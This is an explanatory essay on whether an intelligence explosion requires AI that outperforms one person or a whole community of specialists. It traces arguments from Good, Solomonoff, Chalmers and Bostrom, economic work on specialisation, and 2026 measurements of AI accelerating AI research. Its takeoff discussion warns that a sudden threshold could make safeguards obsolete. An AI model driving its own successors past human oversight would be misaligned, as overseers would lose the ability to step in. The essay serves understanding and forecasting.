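# Does an intelligence explosion need AI that outperforms one person, or AI that outperforms a community of specialists?

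## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that could outdo every human at intellectual activities could also design better machines. By 2026 the leading AI companies were handing much of their own engineering to AI systems, and the question of how good those systems must get before an explosion could start had become a practical one.

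Good compared his machine with one man, however clever. But modern AI systems are built by thousands of specialists using tools and knowledge they inherited, and most of them could not do each other's jobs. Some writers hold that an intelligence explosion can begin once one AI system matches or exceeds one human (the single-person threshold). Others hold that AI must first match the combined ability of the specialised people who now build it (the group threshold). Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, gives a blunt version of the objection behind the group threshold: no human has ever single-handedly created something superior to a human, so no single AI will create its own superior either, and creating a superintelligence (a system far beyond human cognitive ability) would take the brainpower and tools of a civilisation.

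### The loop and the explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps build its successors, whether or not the loop accelerates. The loop might produce an intelligence explosion, or it might speed up AI development a little and then fizzle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the "singularity" as the hypothetical end state.

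Writers use these terms in different ways. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies "recursive self-improvement" to cases ranging from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. On his usage it has been happening for years, since researchers used AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By that definition, it has not happened yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the term used so inconsistently that they built their analysis around "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical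 extreme in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and the dispute over thresholds concerns the looser sense of self-reinforcing acceleration.

The word "self" is also misleading, because the loop need not be one program rewriting its own code. Ord's examples include AI that designs better chips, develops new processes for manufacturing them, or makes training the next model cheaper or more effective. An AI might also adjust its own weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) or rewrite its harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions). In several of these cases the AI improves something other than itself, and people may do the rest of the work. One turn of the loop takes seconds for a harness, months for a training method, and decades for a successor to the lithography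 machines that print the most advanced chips.

An AI system can get better without the process that improves it getting better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates an AI agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to it. A model could get better at law and medicine every year while its makers went on improving it by the same method. An intelligence explosion needs the improver to improve, so the comparison between machines and people narrows to skill at building AI. Chess programs, for example, surpassed the best human players decades ago without setting off an intelligence explosion.

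### Four units of comparison

The unit of comparison is the person or group whose ability a machine must match. Four such units recur in the literature, often unnamed.

One benchmark is the typical person, such as an office worker who can draft a letter, follow a manual and learn a new program in a week. Definitions of artificial general intelligence are often close to this benchmark. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, defines it as a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains. A machine that matched the office worker at everything would disrupt many labour markets. But it would not necessarily be able to train a leading AI model, since the office worker cannot do so.

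A much higher bar is the best expert in every field. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to reach this bar by 2030 or earlier. Such a machine would equal the best chip designer alive, the best specialist in training algorithms and the best statistician. No human is the best in two of those fields, so the machine would surpass any individual who ever lived. But this bar still compares the machine with one individual at a time. A machine that matches each expert might still achieve less than the experts do together, or it might achieve more, because it holds all their knowledge in one place and doesn't have to coordinate with colleagues.

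The AI laboratory is a different kind of unit, because its ability depends partly on how the work fits together. The research group Epoch AI tried to list the tasks that make up research at a frontier company (one that builds the most capable models). Its list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, each task scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic divides its own work more roughly into engineering (writing code, maintaining infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next). A machine that matched the laboratory would have to do all of these tasks and also join up the results, which is work in itself. For example, once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, the engineers could not review it as fast as it arrived, and review became the new bottleneck.

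The laboratory depends on a society that supplies its chips, power and knowledge. For example, neither an AI company nor the power company that keeps its data centre running makes the lithography machines. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that might limit AI progress, however clever the models become. To match the whole society, AI would have to be able to mine, build, repair and generate power as well as think.

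AI does not have to reach these levels in order. A machine might well equal a laboratory at AI research and still be worse than the office worker at packing a suitcase.

### Three questions under one name

People who ask when the intelligence explosion will start may be asking when AI begins to speed up AI research, when the speed-up sustains itself, or when AI could continue the research without human help. An imaginary laboratory can show how these differ.

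Suppose an AI laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, who spend 40 per cent of their time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, reading results and arguing about what to do next. A new AI tool halves the coding time. A project that took 100 days now takes 80, so the laboratory moves 1.25 times as fast. AI has begun to speed up AI research, even though the tool doesn't match any one of the 1,000 researchers and may be hopeless at everything except code.

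Whether the speed-up sustains itself depends on how long later generations take to build if headcount and computing power stay fixed. Suppose the laboratory took twelve months to build a new generation of model before it had the coding tool. Every generation brings the same proportional gain in capability, but each takes 20 per cent more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. With the tool, the next generation takes about 11.5 months. If that generation cuts coding to almost no time, the laboratory runs at 1.6 times its old speed, and the one after takes 10.8 months. Development times are now falling, as they would in an explosion, but the other 60 per cent of the work is no faster. This caps the laboratory at 1.67 times its old speed even if coding takes no time, so the following generation takes 12.4 months, longer than the laboratory needed before it had any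 AI. Computer engineers call this cap Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own problems with code review.

For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work, or get better at it, faster than the problems get harder. (Formally, a 1 per cent rise in the level of the technology must raise the rate of improvement by more than 1 per cent.) Replacing any given number of people, even everyone, would not guarantee this. An AI that did exactly the work of the 1,000, at the same cost and no faster, would leave the laboratory's pace unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues criticise Good and some later writers for treating full automation of AI research as enough for an explosion, when diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and places the transition at a stability boundary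 in the whole research system, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence. If that is right, every unit of comparison is at best a proxy for that boundary.

If the laboratory dismissed all 1,000 researchers and progress continued, AI could run the laboratory without human researchers, which is what Anthropic means by recursive self-improvement. People outside would still maintain the grid, make the chips and replace broken parts. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a far stricter milestone, an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without any humans at all. That milestone compares AI with a whole society, of which the 1,000 researchers are a tiny part. An explosion might run for some time on chips already installed, well before AI could make its own, and a self-sufficient AI population might grow steadily and never explode.

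The evidence in late 2026 differs from question to question, which is a good reason to keep the questions separate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside and reported that capability progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the gain, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So progress has begun to speed up. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the loop was strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks the point at which AI no longer needs humans is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never come.

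### What counts as one system

"One AI system" can mean thousands of copies working at once, each on its own task, so it is not equivalent to one person. Training a model produces a file of weights, which a company can load onto many computers. By Hastings-Woodhouse's figures, training takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running the result, so a developer with enough computing power to train an AI researcher can also run many copies of it. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reports an estimate by more than 20 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that once AI reaches expert level, a single frontier developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

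"One system" can therefore mean the file, one running copy, one copy with its harness, or the whole fleet. The choice changes where the threshold falls. If a single copy matches a single researcher, the developer could run 1,000 copies the same day and match the laboratory's headcount. Someone who believes in the single-person threshold would say that one system did this, while someone who believes in the group threshold could say that a community did, though the two might agree on every fact.

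In this question, "AI" could mean a single model or a group of agents running on it. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and the scoring scheme. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents working in parallel, for 800 hours in total. They could be counted as one system because they ran on the same model, or as a small research group because of how they worked.

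Definitions can't settle whether many copies of an AI would amount to a community of specialists. Salvaggio points out that today's agents are many instances of the same training, and he argues that the self-improvement loop needs diverse inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects as implausible the assumption that enough copies of a weaker AI can replace a more capable one in AI research. But copies might avoid some problems of human communities, such as the years it takes to train each new member. Hinton has speculated that all the copies could share whatever one of them learned.

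### How much warning, and where to look for it

If the single-person threshold is right and AI is easy to copy, the decisive change could come with one model release that gives thousands of copies the last skill they needed to do a researcher's work. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such a sudden threshold could make safeguards obsolete, and that a company could cross it without realising. She contrasts it with a slow ramp, which the researcher Paul Christiano thinks more likely, in which AI becomes steadily more useful to AI research and people have time to step in. A group threshold fits the slow ramp more naturally, since outsiders could watch machines take over one task after another. But if a single missing skill holds back everything else, AI could also gain the abilities of a whole laboratory at once. The paper Stan covered urges governments to prepare now: "Once an intelligence explosion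 begins, the window for action may close."

The unit of comparison also determines which evidence is useful. To compare AI with one person, the useful evidence is test scores from a model and an expert given the same task. For a laboratory, better signs are the share of tasks that AI does unaided, where work piles up, and whether models acquire research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. For a society, the relevant evidence is robots and chip factories.

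Some measures track the pace of AI progress without comparing AI with people. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged in November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company said it "may imminently" do so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's published figures on how badly its models predict unseen text. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Figures like these show a change of pace early, but they do not by themselves reveal the cause, which could be AI researchers or simply more computing power. Ord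 would also like frontier laboratories to report their generation times, meaning how long one turn of the loop takes.

All of this assumes that someone outside the company can see the measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

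## 1965 to 2014: the first arguments and whom they measured machines against

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever", and argued that it would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

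With the steps that he left to the reader, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone builds a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed this machine.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself.
6. The better machine can do the same in turn, and so can each of its successors.

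The philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out steps 4 and 5 in *The Singularity*. But step 5 does not follow if the humans in step 4 worked together, because a machine that designs better than any one human may still design less well than a group of humans.

### Any man, however clever

Under Good's definition, the machine would have to beat the best expert in every field, including the best physicist at physics and the best circuit designer at designing circuits, but it would not have to beat them all working together.

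Suppose 100 specialists take a year to design a computer, each working on a different part. An ultraintelligent machine could do each part better than its specialist, but even working ten times as fast, it would need ten years to do all 100 parts alone, while the specialists produced a new design every year. To overtake them, it would have to work over 100 times as fast, run over 100 copies of itself, or save a great deal of work by holding the whole design in one mind. Good's definition doesn't settle whether it could, because he did not say how far "far surpass" is. He did expect electronic components to run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and a machine that much faster than a person would easily outpace 100 specialists. But he thought the machine would probably also need something like the brain's massive parallelism.

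Step 2 also has a problem. If no individual can design a whole modern computer, a machine could be better than every individual at designing computers and still be unable to design a whole one.

Good did not picture a lone inventor. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small", and he put the cost of simulating a whole brain at about a hundred billion dollars. He also gave his machine a large information-retrieval system, so it would have humanity's recorded knowledge to draw on. But when he estimated what the machine would be worth, he used one man as the unit. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for the machine. (He added that the sign was uncertain.)

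Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He offered no calculation for this estimate, which covers only the gap between an ordinary person and the cleverest one. The gap between the cleverest person and a community of specialists could be much greater.

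### From one machine to many

Good had made versions of the argument before 1965, with looser comparisons. Good (1959) required only that a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, be "good enough" to start designing a better one. He expected a very short transition from no very good machine to a great many excellent ones.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) compared groups of machines with human committees. He expected machines to communicate so well that they could act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over committees, whose members have to talk to each other. He thought that if the machines were linked closely enough, whether to count them as one or many would be "a matter of definition". In a note, he considered whether a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can, but he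 thought there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of the head.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Solomonoff (1985) set separate milestones for machines comparable to one person and machines comparable to a community of specialists. His list begins with the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that started the modern field of AI, followed by a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and a machine that can read almost any English text. Milestone E is a machine with general problem-solving capacity near a human's in the fields its makers designed it for. Milestone F is a machine with capacity near that of the whole computer science community, and Milestone G is a machine with many times that capacity.

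He proposed getting from E to F by copying the machine. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science. Once one machine could match a human, building 10,000 duplicates should take little more than ten years. He expected hardware costs to keep halving about every four years and the new artificial computer scientists to help. Training the first machine would be expensive, but the next would cost very little to train because the contents of the first machine's memory could be transferred to it.

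Solomonoff put the feedback into two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy new members. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. He set *A* at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the human community has.

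For any positive *R*, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time under the equations. It takes about 4.6 years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and about 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01. Cutting the budget to one hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, probably because computing could not keep getting cheaper. But with *R* at 0.1, he thought the community could easily grow a hundredfold in those 11 years, which would be Milestone G.

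In these equations, the ten-thousandth artificial researcher adds as much to the rate of progress as the first, so the rate doesn't jump when the machines equal the human community. The comparison with one human still matters, because a machine must be able to do a computer scientist's job before anyone can buy 10,000 of them. Solomonoff therefore treated matching one person as the requirement for the process to start, and matching the community as a measure of how far it had gone.

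Solomonoff's weakest assumption is that 10,000 duplicates make a community. Duplicates of one machine begin with the same knowledge and the same gaps, unlike real computer scientists, and he did not explain how the copies would come to specialise. In an afterword, he questioned his arithmetic. He wrote that two scientists who work more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, but far more if they communicate very well. Speech limits how much human scientists can exchange, whereas the parts of one large machine could have full access to each other. He therefore suspected that he had overestimated the machine needed to match the community by a factor of at least 3 to 10. His argument gives a reason to expect a lower group threshold than a headcount suggests, although he had no measurements to support it.

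### When a community designs the first AI

Chalmers called growth in the number of artificial researchers a "population explosion" and distinguished it from an explosion in intelligence itself. For the latter he defined three levels: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that, barring "defeaters" such as a disaster or a decision to stop, there will be AI within centuries, AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades.

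All three levels compare a machine with an individual, but a community carries out the second step. Chalmers's extension premise is that AI will soon lead to AI+, because its makers will probably have used an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning and artificial evolution both seem extendible, but biological reproduction does not, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Human researchers could keep extending a good method past the level of the cleverest person until the machine surpassed the whole community. But that might take much more extending than Chalmers's premise requires. He wrote in his 2012 response to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, that a small, finite amount is enough.

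In the third step, Chalmers named the first AI+ "AI1" and its creator "AI0". He argued that because AI1 is more intelligent than AI0 by some amount, it can design an AI2 that is more intelligent than AI1 by at least that amount, and so on. This depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

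Chalmers described AI0 as the "human or artificial" creator of AI1, and in his formal version he wrote "Let AI0 be us". If "us" means one person, AI0 may not exist, because no one person could build a modern AI system. If it means a community, the first AI+ may be less capable than its creator, since AI+ only has to beat the most intelligent individual. Chalmers treated the existence of AI1 as true by definition once there is AI+, but if the designer is a community, someone would have to show that the machine surpasses that community.

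A made-up example shows how this affects the proportionality thesis. The best human designer scores 100, a whole laboratory scores 1,000, and the laboratory builds a machine that scores 110. The machine counts as AI+. But if design capacity is proportional to ability, and a designer that scores 1,000 can build a machine that scores 110, then the new machine working alone can build only one that scores about 12.

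Now suppose the machine joins the laboratory and their abilities add up. Together they score 1,110, so they can build a machine that scores 122. When that machine replaces the first, the next scores 123, and no later machine ever reaches 124. The proportionality thesis holds at every step, yet progress stalls. If the laboratory instead runs ten copies of each new machine, the second generation scores 231, the third 364 and the fourth 511, with a bigger gain each time. So the thesis can still hold when a community is the first designer, but it no longer shows that one AI+ is enough to start an explosion. The example assumes that ten copies are worth ten equally able specialists.

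Chalmers could reply that his argument does not depend on a particular starting level. He allowed that a system well below human intelligence might start the process if it could improve itself or design better successors. He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", using instead any "self-amplifying" capacity, such as programming ability, that grows along with the ability to create systems with more of it. This version suits a community better, because a laboratory's programming ability is easier to judge than its intelligence. It still requires that "we" can create something with more of the capacity than we have.

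He thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might produce a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. He replied that small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He suggested that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average human would design nothing important. But he credited Turing alone with the work of a community, since many other people contributed to the computer.

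Chalmers wrote in 2012 that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles commenting on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since his argument might depend largely on it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any human measure of intelligence would be too human-centred. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley came closer to the thesis with a parody about a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Since training teachers is a teaching activity, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. AI design may not have those limits, but the parody shows that surpassing every individual at an activity does not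 guarantee an explosion.

### A baseline for a person and a baseline for civilisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines two baselines for judging machine intelligence. The "human baseline" is the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Bostrom fixed both at roughly their 2014 levels so that later improvements in people would not change them.

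Bostrom used the two baselines to measure how long a "takeoff" lasts. A takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline, continues past the civilisation baseline, and ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above humanity's combined ability. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He did not claim that matching one adult would be enough to make the process explosive.

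The change comes at the "crossover", the point at which the system itself begins to do most of the work of improving it. Bostrom described the speed of progress with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from the project's engineers and from work elsewhere in the world that the project can use. After it, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each gain in ability increases the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, it cancels out the added effort and growth is only linear, so even a system past the crossover might not produce an intelligence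 explosion.

The crossover is close to a group threshold. In a laboratory of 1,000 equally productive researchers, a system that does the work of one of them supplies about a tenth of a per cent of the effort. It reaches the crossover only when it does more than all the people combined, including outsiders whose work the laboratory uses. Bostrom expected the project to attract many more researchers and much more money once it looked promising. That would speed up progress but also raise the crossover, because the machine would have to outdo more human effort.

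Bostrom argued that a machine matching one adult could come to outwork a large organisation mainly because its owners could run more copies on more computers. He thought enough hardware might already exist when the software arrived. He also suggested that copies of an emulation, a working reproduction of a human brain in software, could each train in a different field at electronic speed. A single scanned brain might therefore supply most of the experts an economy needs. Copies with a common goal would avoid some of the conflicts that slow down human organisations, and copies of an AI program might also share what they learned by exchanging data.

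Bostrom distinguished three ways of being superintelligent, and each bears differently on the comparison with a community:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.
- A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system, including existing groups of people.
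- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are compared with chimpanzees or elephants.

A 50% larger world population would fall far short of collective superintelligence. Bostrom's example of what would qualify was MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

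Bostrom thought a collective superintelligence would do best on problems that people can split into parts and check separately, or that call for many different skills. A speed superintelligence would be better at long chains of steps that must be done in order. Ordinary minds, however many, might be unable to solve some problems because the parts depend too closely on each other. Bostrom noted that one genius in a cork-lined bedroom can write *In Search of Lost Time*, and doubted that an office building full of hacks could produce its equal. If AI research has problems of this kind, a large population of ordinary machine researchers might stall on them, though Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually develop the others.

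Chalmers had combined speed and numbers in his 2012 reply to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who doubted that machines could get very far beyond human intelligence. Chalmers answered that even if humans were close to the limit of how clever an algorithm can be, faster and more numerous machines might still produce something close to AI++. He imagined a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. The being would have to think about 158 million times as fast as a person, the number of seconds in five years, and also do the work of hundreds of people at once. It would surpass a community without being cleverer than its members. But the Manhattan Project also built factories, enriched uranium and tested a bomb, and faster thinking could not fit that work into a second. Critics such as Ramez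 Naam and Magnus Vinding have argued that a machine would have to match a whole society of specialists, including the people who do such work.

Bostrom did not estimate how much effort a machine would need to supply to reach the crossover. One reader complained about this in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter. The reader accepted that a promising project would attract more effort, but pointed out that this happens all the time and no project grows large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs.

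The same discussion contains a good objection to another of Bostrom's scenarios, in which a system reaches human level and then reads the whole Library of Congress within weeks. A machine that could read so fast would presumably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Language models developed in roughly that order. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of internet text long before the models could do a researcher's job. Bostrom's expectation about copies has held up better, since training a model still takes far more computing power than running it.

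## 1992 to 2017: what economics says about specialists, teams and machines

Solomonoff and Bostrom both expected that people could turn one capable machine into a community by copying it. Whether the copies could replace specialists depends on why human specialists outperform equally able generalists. Economists have studied that question since the eighteenth century.

### Why people specialise

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labour, in which each worker specialises in part of a job. In his pin factory, ten men who divided up the steps made about 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained man working alone might not have made twenty. Smith attributed the gain to practice, the time workers save by not switching between jobs, and the machines people invent when they concentrate on one task. In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage added that someone who does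 one step has only one step to learn, and that an employer can match people to tasks instead of paying a master craftsman to do an apprentice's work. He thought this applied to mental work too, and gave the example of a French project to calculate mathematical tables, in which a few mathematicians chose the formulas and dozens of assistants, most of whom could only add and subtract, did the sums.

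Most of these advantages would exist even if everyone had the same talents. The economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, built a model in which all workers start out identical and become different by learning different things. A product requires many tasks, and a team can produce only as much as its slowest task allows. In a team of *n* people, each takes an equal share of the tasks, so a larger team leaves each member with fewer tasks and more time to master each one. Net output per member is

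y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *H* is general knowledge, and γ is how much that knowledge helps. θ is how much a worker gains from spending more time learning each task. The second term is the cost of coordinating many specialists' work, where λ sets the size of the cost and β sets how fast it grows with the team. Becker and Murphy include shirking, disputes over shares and misunderstandings in this cost.

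Suppose A·H^γ is 10, θ is 0.5, and λ and β are both 1. Someone working alone produces 9. The best team has 25 members, who each produce 25, so together they produce as much as about 69 people working alone. A team of 100 would produce nothing, because coordination would use up all its output. Doubling the knowledge term to 20 raises the best team size from 25 to 100, while doubling the coordination cost instead lowers it to about six.

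If research works like this, a headcount can understate the gap between one person and a community. In the example, a machine that matched one lone worker would have to become 69 times as productive, not 25 times, to match the team. Under the same model, Solomonoff's 10,000 duplicates could become specialists even if they started out identical, provided each could learn something different, but they would then have to coordinate.

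Smith thought the size of the market limited specialisation. Becker and Murphy replied that a large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills, so it has enough patients for them to specialise further. The paediatricians don't each treat a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors. Growing knowledge, however, encourages specialisation. Probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent in the United States by the late twentieth. Becker and Murphy offered these cases as illustrations, and accepted that market size could explain some of them.

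### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Jones (2008) started from the fact that everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation of inventors has to study for longer, learn a smaller part of the field, or both. Those who learn a smaller part then need teammates. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who could do that.

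Jones tested the idea on American patents. His data covered 2.9 million patents granted from 1963 to 1999, with inventors' names for the 2.1 million granted after 1975. To find ages, he used a program to look up 224,152 inventors on a public-records website, and it found a unique match for 56,281.

All three of Jones's measures moved in the direction he expected. The average patent had 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 by the end of the period. Among inventors who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors working alone switched between 414 technological fields from one patent to the next, and that rate fell by about 6 per cent per decade. The inventors whose ages he found were not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also appeared within that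 group.

People became narrower as they studied longer. If they had studied longer only for other reasons, such as richer families or more generous grants, they should have become broader. Jones also compared fields. He estimated the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors switched fields less. But inventors got their first patent at an average age of about 29 in 31 of the 36 technological categories, however much there was to learn.

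Jones explained this with a model in which people choose their field and how much to study. Few people would enter a field that required extra years of study for the same income, so the length of study evens out across fields. People in deeper fields therefore learn a smaller share of their field's knowledge. If each inventor can learn a quarter of the knowledge in a field, a project needs a team of four. If that knowledge doubles and each newcomer learns 50% more than before, each covers three-sixteenths of it, and a project needs a team of six.

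Academic research also shifted towards teams. Across 19.9 million articles in the Web of Science database, the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The share of social science papers written by teams rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent over the same period. In mathematics it rose from 19 to 57 per cent, so expensive equipment can't be the whole explanation. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote over 90 per cent of papers.

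Teams also came to write the most influential papers. In science and engineering, papers by teams received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the late 1950s, a solo author was still more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By the late 1990s, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Excluding self-citations reduces the teams' advantage by only about 5 to 10 per cent. These figures don't prove that teamwork makes research better, since the best researchers may attract more collaborators and money. But they suggest that "any man however clever" was already becoming a worse measure of the research frontier when Good wrote the phrase in 1965.

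Teams have kept growing. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled 47,959 articles from six fields and estimated that teams grew by 37.3 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while the topics of each paper became narrower. Established researchers did not clearly become narrower over the same period, which fits Jones less well, so something besides narrowing expertise may also be enlarging teams.

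Language models can supply some knowledge of every field, but there is little sign yet that they are turning scientists back into generalists. Nee and colleagues found no systematic break from earlier trends after 2022. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) used statements of who did what on 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, fewer people shared each task and each researcher did a narrower range of tasks, mainly in teams whose members had never worked together before. They compared teams before and after the release, not teams that used AI with teams that didn't, so their results can't show that ChatGPT caused the change.

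### Twenty specialities

If a project needs 20 specialities and each takes five years to learn, one person would need 100 years to learn them all. Twenty people could learn one each in five years and still have most of their careers left. The total is 100 years of study in both cases, but training 20 people in all 20 specialities would take 2,000.

If a machine learned no faster than a person, its developer could set 20 copies to learn one speciality each, and they would also be ready in five years. The developer could then copy the trained machines without further training. Staffing 1,000 such projects with people would take 20,000 specialists and 100,000 years of study, and their successors would have to start again when they retired. The machines would need only 100 years of training in total, for any number of projects and for as long as the specialities were useful.

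So three causes of human specialisation don't apply to machines. A trained model doesn't age, although its knowledge can go out of date. Slow learning matters much less when a developer only has to train a model once, and real training runs take months. Knowledge that one machine has acquired is easy to copy. Jones thought that better education might one day offset the growing burden of knowledge, but he expected human physiology to limit how fast people could pass knowledge on, and that limit doesn't apply to copying a file.

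However, a machine has to learn each speciality from data, experiments or a teacher before that knowledge can be copied, and AI research keeps creating specialities that nobody has learned yet. If the project needs a twenty-first speciality that takes five years of experiments to establish, 1,000 copies of the first 20 will not supply it immediately.

The 20 trained copies would also still be specialists that have to coordinate their work. To avoid that, the developer would have to train one model in all 20 specialities. Whether this works depends on how badly the skills interfere with each other when they share weights.

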